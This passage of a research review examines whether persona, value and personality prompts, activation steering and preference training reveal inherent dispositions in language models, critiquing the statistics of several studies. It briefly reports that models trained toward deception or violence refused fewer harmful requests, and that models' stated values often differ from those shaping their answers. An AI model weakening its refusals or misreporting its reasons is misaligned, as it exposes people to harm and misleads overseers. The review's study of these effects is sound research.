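| Agreeableness | +6.50 | 8.06 | 73.8% |
| Conscientiousness | +5.82 | 6.31 | 88.1% |
| Neuroticism | −1.86 | 4.00 | 57.1% |

Openness and extraversion clearly affect scores, and the gap between their high and low levels has the same direction in about nine out of ten model-task pairs. For neuroticism, the direction is barely more consistent than chance. A high level can score better than a low one without improving on the unsteered model. On BBH, for example, a high level of openness lowered scores, but by less than a low level did. For Llama 3, no fixed setting scored higher than the unsteered model on BBH, MuSR or GSM8K.

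The gaps could have several causes. The model may have learned from its training text to associate curiosity with good reasoning. The low levels may also cause more disturbance, because they involve more neurons or move the model further from its usual behaviour. Chatbots are generally sociable and cooperative, so making one withdrawn may take a larger change than making it outgoing. The gap would then reflect the model's default personality rather than a link between personality and reasoning. A simpler possibility is that a reserved character writes shorter answers and so leaves out steps that help it solve the problem. Measuring answer length and the size of each change to the activations would help separate these causes.

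Chen and colleagues favour a parallel with human psychology, in which openness is associated with higher intelligence and anxiety with poorer concentration. They report that 14 of 19 comparisons went in the direction that research on people predicts. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce at least 14 matches about 3% of the time. But their rates for individual traits imply more than 19 comparisons, so it is unclear what the count includes. Most of the predictions are also for better performance at the more admired level of a trait, which the lean explanation would predict too.

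Reasoning became less sensitive to personality in the largest model. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the effects on BBH and GSM8K peaked at 7 billion and were close to noise at 14 billion. The effect on IFEval remained strong at every size. The same steering might have induced weaker traits in the largest model, but the effect on IFEval suggests that it still changed the model's behavior. The trend is tentative because it comes from one family with only one model above 7 billion. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the large reasoning losses in small models also occur in much bigger ones, such as those that write programs for days at a time.

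The pattern was less regular on knowledge questions, and Chen and colleagues conclude that expert knowledge depends more on the individual model. But the unsteered models scored only 23% to 31% on GPQA, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Scores this close to chance can't fall much under any personality, and small changes in them are probably noise.

The researchers also proposed choosing a personality for each question, based on which ones had worked for Llama 3 on a similar question. They report 79% accuracy on MuSR, compared with 54% for the best fixed setting. But they counted a question as solved if any of the recommended personalities could solve it, so the method had several attempts at each question, while the fixed setting had one. The result therefore doesn't show that personality steering can improve accuracy when the model answers only once.

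### Values added by training

Training can also give a model a value without any prompt. Arora and colleagues did this with open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters, using existing pairs of replies in which people or models had marked one as better. For each of 15 values, they kept the pairs where only one reply expressed the value and trained the model to prefer that reply, even if it had been marked as worse. They then asked the models for texts on political issues and measured how often the replies expressed the target value.

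| Model | No added value | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| Mistral, base | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-trained | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| Mistral, instruction-trained | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |
| OLMo 2, instruction-trained | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |

In the instruction-trained models, a prompt had far more effect than training. In the base models, combining the two had much more effect than the prompt and training did separately, as if training had made the models responsive to the prompt. This fits the idea that prompted values rely on a general ability to follow instructions. The format may also have contributed, because base models given only a prompt received it without the conversation layout used in the other conditions.

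Prompting also had the side effect of reducing the number of different values a model expressed, while training increased it, slightly in the instruction-trained models and more in the base models. Prompted vectors also produced less varied wording in the study by Han and colleagues, so value prompts appear to narrow a model's range of expression fairly generally. This could matter on an open-design task if the model also considered fewer approaches, but neither study tested that.

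The stable scores on MMLU and GSM8K are weak evidence about neutral tasks, because training alone had raised expression of the target value by less than two points in the instruction-trained models. Such a small change can't show much about how a model's values affect its accuracy. Arora and colleagues also don't specify whether the value prompt was present during these tests. If it was absent, the scores provide no evidence about value prompts.

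The training data may matter as much as the value. In an earlier study by Ibrahim and others, training models to be warmer and more empathetic lowered their scores on question answering. Arora and colleagues suggest that their own models kept their accuracy because the existing pairs of replies were designed partly to improve question answering, whereas Ibrahim and others used replies that GPT-4 had rewritten to sound warmer. If so, a loss of accuracy after training for empathy may come from the style of the examples rather than from empathy, much as a shift under a value prompt may come from the prompt's wording.

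Other side effects clearly depended on the value. With training and a prompt combined, models refused more harmful requests when the added value was empathy, honesty or legality. They refused fewer when it was deception or violence, and fewest when it was creativity. A compliance effect common to all value prompts can't explain changes in opposite directions, so the content of the value must matter too. Because the training and the prompt were used together, these results can't show which was responsible.

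Default habits were also the hardest to label. When annotators checked replies that an automatic labeller had marked as expressing a value, they confirmed 99% of the labels for violence but only 38% of those for empathy. Arora and colleagues think this is because chatbots express empathy so routinely that people notice it only when a reply goes further than usual. A method that relies on such labels could therefore miss a default tendency because the model shows it all the time.

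## What stays stable across personas, wordings and models

One way to look for a disposition in a model is to vary the prompt widely and see which tendencies persist, since these could reveal a default lean. Another is to repeat one change, such as replacing a cautious persona with a bold one, and check whether the answers shift in the same direction across different wordings, questions and models. A consistent shift would point to a learned association.

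Researchers have tried both approaches on a large scale, but with questions about morals, values and personal choices. These aren't value-neutral tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a model would write a program.

### Two hundred random people

Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *When Prompting Fails to Sway*, looked for what stays stable in language models' moral and value judgments. The final version appeared in July 2026 as *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, but all seven models it tested date from before 2025: three versions of Claude 3, two of Llama 3, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

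Each persona had a randomly drawn age, sex, income, religion, occupation, country and other attributes. One was a divorced Muslim farm owner, born in Macao and living in Italy, with the highest income level and only an early childhood education. Each model answered every question as each of 200 personas, on a six-point scale. The questions came from a questionnaire on Schwartz's values and from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers five moral concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity.

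On average, about 60% of the answers to a question were the same option. Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o strongly agreed more than 90% of the time that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person could do, but they endorsed teaching all children respect for authority only about half the time.

To measure this concentration, Lee and colleagues use an inertia index:

inertia = 1 − H / log₂ 6, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

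Here p is the share of answers that an option receives, and H, the entropy, measures how widely the answers spread over the six options. If every answer falls on one option, H is 0 and inertia is 1. If all six options are equally common, H is log₂ 6, or about 2.58, and inertia is 0. A 60/40 split between two options gives an entropy of 0.97 and an inertia of 0.62.

A persona can change a model's answers even when inertia stays high. For example, a model that always chooses the lowest option by default and always chooses the highest under a persona has an inertia of 1 in both conditions. The researchers therefore also measure steerability, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the answers without a persona and the answers with one. Steerability is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they share no option. If a model always picks one option by default but picks it 60% of the time under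 personas, with the rest on a neighbouring option, its steerability is about 0.24.

The table averages the published figures for the moral questionnaire over the models.

| Moral concern | Inertia, seven models | Steerability, six models |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Loyalty to one's group | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Purity | 0.17 | 0.44 |

Harm and fairness had higher inertia than the other three concerns in every model. Steerability was less uniform than the averages suggest. Personas moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers more on fairness than on purity, and GPT-4o's about as much on harm as on authority. Overall inertia also varied, from 0.17 for the smaller Llama model to 0.47 for the larger one.

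On Schwartz's values, all seven models rated security and self-direction above their own average, and power and stimulation below it. These ratings only partly fit a lean towards conservation, because self-direction is an openness value. People in most societies also rank power low, so this profile may not be peculiar to language models.

### What the personas leave out

Most of the attributes are of little use for predicting a person's views on harm. Someone's income or marital status doesn't indicate whether they mind cruelty to animals, so a model that gives all 200 people the same answer may be interpreting the prompt correctly.

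Answers did change when an attribute was relevant. In a subset of the data, non-religious personas averaged 2.48 on tradition, Protestants 3.76 and Orthodox Christians 4.32. The largest gap between any two religious categories on this value was 1.42 standard deviations, while the gap between the sexes did not exceed 0.17 on any value. Part of that contrast arises because eight religious categories make 28 pairs and two sexes make only one, but a difference of more than a point between non-religious and Protestant personas is still substantial.

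Prompts that state a value outright can have a much broader effect than demographic personas. The Value Anchor prompts of Rozen and colleagues changed scores across the whole circle of values. A model's stability under demographic personas is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to a value prompt.

The study also does not compare the models with people. Two hundred real people might agree about the defenceless animal almost as often as the models did, and might disagree more about authority. Showing that a model is unusually rigid would require comparing its inertia with that of people who have the same attributes.

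Lee and colleagues offer another argument that the leanings are inherent. They repeated the experiment with different sets of 200 personas, and the results correlated at 0.989 to 0.997 on average, depending on the model and questionnaire. They take this as strong evidence that the biases are "deeply rooted in the models". But averages over 200 personas would agree this well even if personas mattered a great deal. Suppose the answers to each question vary from persona to persona with a standard deviation of one point, and the questions' true averages also have a standard deviation of one point. The random error in an average of 200 answers then has a variance of 1/200, so the expected correlation between two sets is:

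1 / (1 + 1/200) ≈ 0.995

Two random samples of 200 people from the same town would also pass this test. The correlations show that 200 personas give a reliable average within one format, but they can't show that the average would stay the same in another format.

### Changing the order of the questions

The study includes one such change. Lee and colleagues repeated the moral questionnaire with 60 personas and a randomised item order. The score for harm fell from +0.60 to +0.14, and the score for authority rose from −0.54 to −0.08. These scores are relative to the average answer, so the gap between harm and authority shrank from 1.14 points to 0.22. The ranking changed as well:

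| Rank | Original order | Randomised order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm | Purity |
| 2 | Purity | Harm |
| 3 | Loyalty | Fairness |
| 4 | Fairness | Authority |
| 5 | Authority | Loyalty |

The researchers conclude that the leanings are not an artefact of presentation, because the harm score stays positive, the authority score stays negative, and the two orders correlate at 0.77. They don't specify what that correlation covers, but it may come from the individual questions, since the five scores correlate at only about 0.49.

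Other details of the check are unclear too. Lee and colleagues introduce it as a test of the order of the answer options but then describe randomising the items, whose order should make no difference if each question has its own prompt. They don't name the model. The check may have used a different model or setting from the main experiment, because fairness ranked fourth even in the original order. In the main experiment, it ranked first or second in all seven models. On this evidence, the direction of the leanings on harm and authority may be stable, but their size and rank are not.

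Order effects also occur in more recent models. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), Gemini answered a survey on media habits as 1,144 personas in September 2026. Randomising the question order raised the share of personas that reported using short-form video from 33.4% to 60.1% and significantly changed five of the eight measures. In the fixed order, the short-form video question came right after questions on streaming services and YouTube, which may have lowered the share.

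Models differ in how sensitive they are to the order of questions and answer options. In *CAPE* (2025), reordering the questions left the personality profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo stable but shifted those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reversed the answer options on a depression questionnaire. Scores fell far enough to change the severity category for GPT-4o mini and a Llama model, but rose slightly for a Qwen model.

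One cause of order effects is that a model's earlier answers remain in the conversation. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated this cause in 22 open models by putting a "yes" or "no" in the model's own previous turn, for example in reply to whether chess is a sport, and measuring how its answer to a different question about chess changed. The two conversations differed only in that token, so it must have caused the change. In every model, removing one direction from the activations eliminated at least 83% of the effect. The way models used the earlier answer was less stable, and in one small Qwen model, changing only the system prompt reversed its sign. An order effect can therefore come from a mechanism that many models share and still push answers in different directions.

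### Repeats, rewordings and other formats

A model can give nearly the same answers when a questionnaire is repeated but different ones when its language or format changes. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), simulated survey respondents' average answers to an item differed by 0.05 points between two runs of the same questionnaire and by 0.26 points between its Lithuanian and English versions. Presenting one subscale at a time instead of the whole survey shifted one Llama model's scores by as much as 1.26 standard deviations.

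Answers to two wordings of the same questions can correlate highly and still lead to different conclusions. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), answers to 62 political items correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with answers to paraphrases of those items. But one of five models had a reliably lower economic score in Spanish than in English with the official wording, and four did with the paraphrases. The correlation was high because answers differed much more between questions than between languages.

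A model's answers about values also depend on the task it is given. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to play someone from a country, to answer a user from that country, or to predict how people there would respond. Naming the country often changed the answers substantially, but the prediction prompt moved them towards real survey results most reliably in three of the four models. A model whose answers barely change in role-play may therefore still have information about how people differ, which another prompt can bring out.

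Averages can also stay the same while the rank order of individual personas changes. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), models played the same characters after conversations on various topics, and the characters' rank order on Schwartz's values was less stable than people's. Even for a single persona, stability can depend on the measure. *Stable Personas* (2026) compared strongly marked personas at the sixth and eighteenth turns of a conversation. Self-ratings rose by 0.2 points on average, while observers' ratings of how strongly the models expressed the persona fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points.

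*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) is the most recent test of stability across identities. It covers eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were given one-sentence identities such as "You are a philosopher." and "You are a tax accountant." The identities barely changed the models' answers on a first questionnaire, which asked whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, but they changed many answers on a second questionnaire about human nature, authority and knowledge. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the first questionnaire measures something closer to a stable disposition.

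The difference might instead come from how the questionnaires work. The first averages between 5 and 15 ratings for each belief, so small changes can cancel out. The second forces a choice between positions, so a slight change in preference can flip the answer. Stronger interventions also changed the stable beliefs. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and care raised the ratings for "safe" and "alive" by a medium amount. In the six models tested this way, a long conversation between two copies of the model raised all four ratings.

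Unlike the inertia study, this one compares the models with people. With no system prompt, the eight models on average described the world as less good, safe, enticing and alive than 5,171 adults did, although Claude Opus 5 came close to the human average on the first three. Llama 3.1 70B's scores on three of the four beliefs were within the human range before it was trained as an assistant and below that range afterwards. This is good evidence of a default lean, at least relative to these mostly American respondents, and the lean also holds under several short identities. But nobody has shown that a model that describes the world as bleak writes more cautious code.

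### A movement that recurs

A model's answer under a given persona can be split into the average over all personas and that persona's difference from the average. Inertia concerns the average, while a value prompt affects the difference. Zhou and colleagues studied these differences in September 2026 by changing one attribute at a time and checking whether the resulting changes in the answers followed a pattern.

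Their 57 attributes include risk tolerance, religious belief and guiding values such as fairness. The questions ask for opinions, decisions or judgements of other people's behaviour, and the model must choose A or B. One offers a choice between joining a neighbourhood clean-up and visiting an exhibition. The effect of an attribute is:

effect = log odds of A with one attribute value − log odds of A with another

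The log odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B. If a model gives A a probability of 73% when answering as someone who accepts risk and 50% when answering as someone who avoids it, the log odds are about 1 and 0. The effect is the difference between them, about 1, and works like an opposed-pair contrast.

The researchers measured these effects in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair made up of a base model and a version with further training. The further training mostly strengthened the effects, but unevenly. In OLMo-3, the first stage of this training strengthened the effect for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender on all three types of question.

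Zhou and colleagues then tried to predict the trained model's effects on 45 new questions from the base model's effects on the same questions. The simplest method, shared scaling, multiplies all the effects by one number, which assumes that training changes only their overall strength. Refitting estimates a separate multiplier for each of the 171 combinations from the same model's answers to 181 other questions. Reuse takes the 171 multipliers from a different pair of models and scales them all by one number. If training changed persona effects in the same way in every pair of models, reuse should work nearly as well as refitting.

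Reuse predicted worse than shared scaling in 40 of 42 transfers between pairs, significantly so in 29, and was never significantly better. A more flexible version, which could reduce the weight given to the borrowed pattern, avoided the losses but gained almost nothing. Noise in the borrowed multipliers explains little of this, since in a simulation it accounted for at most 17% of the gap between reuse and refitting in the 29 significant cases.

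These losses are modest, though. The researchers score a prediction by the share of the effects' total squared size that it explains. Reuse typically scored about 2 percentage points lower than shared scaling. Refitting helped most in OLMo-3, where it gained 3.1 points and cut the typical error by 4%. Training therefore has an attribute-specific influence in some models that doesn't carry over to others, but one common multiplier already explains most of the effects.

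### When similar patterns predict badly

Rewording the prompt caused a similar problem within a single pair. The new wording described the persona in the third person, as a survey respondent whose answer the model had to give. Refitting the multipliers then predicted better than reusing the old ones in all six pairs tested, by 0.8 to 3.9 points. Replacing only the worked examples did less harm, and the old pattern still predicted better than shared scaling in four of the six pairs.

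This did not show in the uncentred correlations, which were calculated without first subtracting each pattern's average. When both the wording and the examples changed, the old and new multipliers appeared almost identical, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Subtracting the averages lowered the correlations to between 0.15 and 0.63.

A version of their two-number example shows why. Suppose training multiplies the effect of risk tolerance by 1.1 and the effect of religion by 0.9 under one prompt, and swaps the two multipliers under another.

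| | Risk tolerance | Religion | Correlation between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipliers, first prompt | 1.1 | 0.9 | |
| Multipliers, second prompt | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.98 |
| First prompt, average removed | +0.1 | −0.1 | |
| Second prompt, average removed | −0.1 | +0.1 | −1.00 |

The uncentred correlation is high because all four numbers are close to 1. It mostly reflects the multiplier that the attributes share and is barely affected by the differences between them, which are exactly opposite in the two prompts. If the base effects are equal, predicting the second prompt's effects from the first's gives about four times the squared error of using a multiplier of 1 for both attributes.

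The correlations above 0.99 in the inertia study have a related weakness. They are that high mostly because some questions get much more agreement than others under any set of personas. To test whether a persona or value prompt has a stable effect, a researcher should first subtract the pattern of answers that all the prompts share.

### How much carries over

Some of the other tests by Zhou and colleagues measure how much of the effects persists when the persona, wording or model changes, rather than how training altered them. In each row of the table, the prediction uses effects measured elsewhere, with one adjustment for strength.

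| Source of the predicted effects | Share of the trained model's effects explained |
|---|---|
| Same model, different wording | 70% to 82% |
| Its own base model, same wording | 62% to 79% |
| A trained model from another pair, same wording | 38% to 70%, with a median of 47% |

Within one model, then, most of the pattern survives rewording, but its strength may change. For Qwen3, effects measured with the first wording explained only 28% of those measured with the second without adjustment, and 81% after a single rescaling. On the fish problem, the ethical rewordings of the openness and conservation statements also changed the size of the effects but not their direction.

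Swapping the order of the two answer options also had limited influence. The effects in the two orders correlated at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model. Subtracting one persona's answer from another's removes any fixed preference for option A, so effects measured this way may depend less on option order than average scores do.

About half of the pattern carries over from one model to another. The highest figure, 70%, is for Tülu and Llama 3.1, which share a base model and differ only in later training. Pairs with different base models have clearly lower figures, which suggests that many associations between a kind of person and a choice come from pretraining.

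Some of this agreement can be explained without a hidden association. A persona who likes the outdoors will probably choose the outdoor activity, and any model that understands the prompt should predict that. Agreement between models also doesn't make an association accurate. On American survey questions, the tested models got the direction of real differences between groups right only 57% to 70% of the time, whereas two halves of the human sample agreed 95% of the time.

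Even an effect that holds across many questions can depend on the rest of the prompt. When Zhou and colleagues inserted or changed a single attribute in a long, detailed profile, its effect in base models was 2% to 10% as large as when it stood alone. A coding agent's instruction file is also long, so a value that has a clear effect in a one-sentence test could have almost none in that file.

The inertia study is evidence of a stable average tilt towards harm avoidance and fairness across demographic personas, within one questionnaire format. The study of persona effects is evidence of conditional dispositions specific to a particular model. These extend to new questions and largely survive rewording, but their strength has to be measured again for each prompt, and only about half of their pattern can be expected in another model.

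## What the cases share, and how to tell an artefact from a disposition

No experiment so far includes every comparison that a claim of inherent bias requires. The table shows which comparisons each main case includes. "Measured default" means that the researchers recorded the model's behaviour without the value, persona or other addition.

| Study | What varied | Task | Placebo | Opposed pair | Several wordings | Measured default | Newest model |
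|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Stated values | Open-design | One | Two | For two values, on one task | Only with a no-values sentence | Claude Opus 5 |
| Sivaprasad and colleagues | Which numbers earn good grades | Picking a sample number | Random grades | Long or short hours favoured | Yes | Yes | GPT-4's generation |
| Arunasalam and colleagues | Nothing | Everyday requests, many not neutral | Not applicable | No | For two tasks | Yes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
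| Gupta and colleagues | Social and political identity | Fixed-answer | "Human" persona | Contrasting identities | Three, in one model | Yes | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Names and favourite colours | Fixed-answer | All 18 prompts | No | Not applicable | Yes | Qwen2.5 72B |
| CrowdStrike | The client's politics or location | Open-design | Harmless contexts, mostly unpublished | None published | 12 contexts, mostly unpublished | Yes | DeepSeek-R1 |
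| Luria | The client's country | One web service | Neutral clients | US and Chinese contractors | With and without a security instruction | Neutral clients only | Qwen3-Coder |
| Han, Lim and colleagues | Value prompts and activations | Mostly questionnaires | No | No | 100 definitions per value | Yes | Open models up to 32B |
| Chen and colleagues | Activations for personality traits | Mostly fixed-answer | No | High and low levels | Not applicable | Yes | Qwen2.5 14B |
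| Lee and colleagues | Demographic personas | Questionnaires | No | No | One change of order | Yes | GPT-4o |
| Zhou and colleagues | One persona attribute | Opinions and choices | No | Yes | Two | No | Open models up to 9B |

Only the case in the first row varies stated values on neutral tasks, and its baseline also mentions values. The cases with a cleaner baseline vary something other than stated values.

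Across the cases, a few words with no bearing on a task can change how a model does it, and the gap between two contrasting conditions usually keeps its direction from one test to the next. The size of these effects varies between cases, and differences in design explain much of that variation.

Prompts differ in how strongly they require imitation, which may partly explain why Gupta and colleagues found large losses on exams and Sorokovikova and colleagues found almost none. The two versions of Game 2048 suggest that the freedom a task leaves the model also matters. So does the choice of statistic. Names and colours look more harmful than the "Human" persona partly because Luz de Araujo and colleagues reported the worst of several results.

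An opposed pair can also matter on one task and not on another. In the coding study, the pooled delta between enhancement and transcendence is +0.24, less than half the +0.58 between openness and conservation. But the delta between enhancement and transcendence is +0.92 in Game 2048 and −0.28 on the fish problem. A researcher who tested the two texts on only one of these tasks would have drawn a different conclusion depending on which task it was.

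### From a shift to a bias, premise by premise

The claim that a value prompt reveals an inherent bias depends on five premises. Each has its own rival explanation, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

| Premise | Rival explanation | Control that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| The answers shifted | Runs vary by chance, or refusals and layout changed | Repeated runs, a correction for the number of comparisons, separate counts of refusals and unreadable answers |
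| The value's content caused the shift | Any added text would have done the same, or working advice in the prompt did it | A set of placebos, an opposed pair, separate prompts for the value and the advice |
| The effect is stable | It belongs to one wording, task or model | Several wordings, tasks and models, chosen in advance |
| It reflects something present without the prompt | The prompt created it by instruction | A measured default, and a test in which nothing tells the model to adopt the value |
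| That something is a bias | It is a fair reading of the request, an ordinary error or a harmless preference | An outside standard, such as an answer key or a swap of names that should make no difference |

How much a model's answers vary by chance depends on the task. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five times, at a setting that keeps randomness low. Both models were highly consistent on mathematics, but they gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions that asked them to predict the emoji in a tweet. A researcher therefore has to measure this variation on the task being studied.

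The choice of outcome measure can also make a chance difference look like a finding. In Game 2048, the placebo's loss is significant when the final programs are scored, at −0.50. Liang and colleagues also scored each run over all fifteen iterations, which reduces the loss to −0.20 and makes it no longer significant. The placebo's loss therefore looks more like chance than it did from the final scores alone. The loss under transcendence looks more real because it is −0.88 on both measures.

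**The value's content caused the shift.** An experiment with the reverse design shows how much the placebo matters. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) added short, irrelevant stories to moral questions. The stories were about something unpleasant (such as a foul smell), pleasant (such as a picnic) or ordinary (such as getting ready for work). The ordinary stories work as a placebo for the unpleasant ones.

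| Effect of an unpleasant story | Compared with no story | Compared with an ordinary story |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B chooses the moral action less often | Over 30 points | Little more than 10 points at most |
| Qwen3 4B judges everyday acts wrong more often | Over 20 points | Over 15 points |
| Gemma 3 4B blames everyone in a dispute more often | 7.1 points | 4.5 points |

None of the four models lost more than about 10 points compared with an ordinary story, so an ordinary story must account for most of Llama's 30-point loss. For Qwen3, most of the effect comes from the story's unpleasantness. A comparison only with no story would have overstated the role of content in all three cases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4.1, the largest model tested, often showed no significant effect.

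A text is a placebo only if the model treats it as irrelevant. When Qwen3 reasoned before answering, it used a story about an untidy roommate to guess the user's mood, and from that, what the user would probably do.

Prompts for two opposed values can still be compared with each other when the placebo gives odd results, so the doubt about the placebo in Game 2048 doesn't affect enhancement's wide lead over transcendence there.

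**The effect is stable.** For the fish problem, the ethical rewordings allow a rough test of this. Averaged over the original statements and three rewordings, openness scores about 56,000 points higher than conservation. If we treat these four versions as a sample of possible wordings, the standard error is about 10,700 points, so the gap is more than five standard errors. However, all four versions give much the same advice, so the test covers only wordings that keep that advice.

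Stability on one subject doesn't guarantee stability on another. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) found that large models answered paraphrases about as consistently as people did, or more so. But across related questions within a topic, Llama 3's inconsistency was close to zero for women's rights and about 0.4 for euthanasia, out of a maximum of about 0.46. Inconsistency varied much less between topics in the version without assistant training.

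**It reflects something present without the prompt.** A values questionnaire can't substitute for measuring a model's default behaviour on the task itself, because different methods give similar models different value profiles. *Do LLMs Have Values?* ranks stimulation first for nine of twelve closed models, including GPT-5. In a study of value conflicts described below, stimulation ranked eighth of ten for GPT-5.2 and fifth for Qwen3-Max. These are different models, but the gap is too wide to treat either profile as a known baseline for a programming task.

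Tests that give the model no role to play are more informative. Li and colleagues, for example, had agents without personas decide whether to trust a partner's answer.

A tendency can be stable and present by default but have nothing to do with values, so these properties alone don't show that it is a bias. On the emoji task, DeepSeek-V3's rate of repeating its most common answer exceeded its accuracy by 53 percentage points. The answer key shows that the model was often consistently wrong, but not why, and a wrong emoji need not express a preference.

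On open-design tasks, a model may not be making any error, so how we judge its behaviour depends on the standard we use. If Claude Opus 5 favours small edits by default, that habit would be a drawback if the aim is a high score on the fish problem, but sensible if people have to maintain the program.

### Whether the prompt took hold

A value prompt that doesn't change a model's behaviour on a neutral task may have failed to instil the value at all. Researchers can check by trying the same prompt on a task where the value should matter. Two such checks had opposite results.

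Moore and colleagues added only the name of a value, such as "universalism", to items from a Schwartz questionnaire. If models can use these names, naming the value that an item measures should change the answer more than naming an unrelated value. Unrelated values changed the answers more, and the researchers concluded that the models could not be steered to Schwartz's values.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces 36 scenarios in which two values conflict. In one, a government plans mass surveillance to prevent terrorism, which sets security against self-direction. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to each scenario without an assigned side and as a stakeholder on each side. GPT-4o then rated how strongly each response expressed a given value, from 1 to 6.

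The ratings should be highest for the stakeholder who favours the value, lower for the neutral response and lowest for the opponent. This order held strictly in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, where chance would produce about 17. The average gap between the two stakeholders was 2.46 points. In a further test, the researchers told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to let a single value govern all their decisions, and that value ranked first in all 20 cases.

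Several differences could explain the disagreement. The 2026 study used newer models and gave them far more information than a single word. The studies also used different measures. Moore and colleagues compared the sizes of effects, which can penalise a model that interprets the values correctly. If a model already gives an item about equality the highest agreement rating, the word "universalism" can't raise that rating but the word "power" can lower it, so the unrelated value has the larger effect.

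The result of 93 out of 100 is also easier to achieve than it seems, because telling a model to argue as a security official amounts to telling it which side to take. The test shows that models can follow such a role on questions about values, but not whether the value would carry over to a packing program.

The way a prompt defines values affects the consistency of a model's answers more than the framing around the definitions does. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini which of Schwartz's values to encourage when advising someone, using twelve versions of the prompt and 50 requests for advice. They measured agreement as the share of answers that matched the most common one. Agreement was between 0.92 and 0.93 whether the prompt described a neutral assistant, an adviser or someone in the situation. It was 0.922 with textbook definitions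 of the values and 0.975 with definitions based on conduct.

So a definition based on conduct produces more consistent answers, but it also adds advice to the prompt. The coding statements have the same weakness. Rakshit and colleagues chose the textbook definitions for their main experiments because the others contained phrases about recommending things to the user. An experimenter who wants to isolate a value may have to accept a less reliable prompt, and should then check how well it works.

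The check should also test what the model does, because the values a model states are often missing from its final answer. Agreement between the values GPT-4o stated and those in its advice was 0.45 (1 is perfect agreement), compared with about 0.30 for random labels. Agreement fell to 0.42 when the model reasoned first, and it also fell for two of the three other models. GPT-4o often mentioned stimulation, power or achievement in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. A coding agent's log entry attributing a change to the agent's values is therefore weak evidence that those values shaped the program.

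### A worked example

Suppose a model takes an exam with no moral content under four conditions. The scores in this table are invented.

| Condition | Score | Difference from no prompt | Difference from placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 80 | – | +3 |
| Placebo | 77 | −3 | – |
| Value A | 79 | −1 | +2 |
| Value B | 74 | −6 | −3 |

The contrast between A and B is 5 points. Whether that is a lot depends on how much scores vary among different wordings of the same value. If they vary with a standard deviation of 2, and other errors are small enough to ignore, then with n wordings of each value:

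standard error of A − B = √(2²/n + 2²/n)

The standard error is 2.8 points with one wording of each value and 1.3 with five. A 5-point difference is therefore 1.8 standard errors with one wording, which could easily be chance, and almost 4 with five.

Running one wording many times doesn't solve this problem. Suppose runs of the same prompt also vary, with a standard deviation of 4, and the budget allows ten runs per value. The standard error is then 3.3 for ten runs of a single wording and 2.2 for two runs of each of five wordings. Except on the fish problem, the coding study ran a single wording of each value ten times. Its p values therefore measure how reliable the effect of that particular text is, not how another statement of the same value would perform.

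### When a value prompt changes little

In the invented example, the prompt for A lowers the score by one point and the prompt for B lowers it by six. A model that already leans toward A would produce this pattern, because a prompt for A would add little and a prompt for B would move the model away from its default. Several other things would also produce it.

The placebo gives a different answer. Compared with it, A raises the score by 2 and B lowers it by 3, so the two effects are nearly symmetrical. A simple measure of the imbalance is:

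imbalance = (score under A + score under B) / 2 − comparison score

The imbalance is −3.5 when measured against no prompt, but only −0.5 when measured against the placebo. With five wordings of each value, the first figure is more than five standard errors from zero, which looks like strong evidence of a lean. The second has a standard error of 1.1, so it is no evidence of one. The apparent lean arose because adding text in itself lowers performance, which hides all of A's benefit and exaggerates B's harm.

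Another possibility is that the model ignored the prompt. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* reports figures that illustrate this, from a 13-billion-parameter model that continued 1,000 dialogues with and without an instruction to express a named value. A classifier then checked the last turn of the dialogue and the model's reply together for that value. The last column gives the rise as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

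| Value | Present without the instruction | Present with it | Share of possible rise achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 78.9% | 92.5% | 64% |
| Conformity | 41.2% | 51.4% | 17% |
| Self-direction | 36.7% | 84.2% | 75% |

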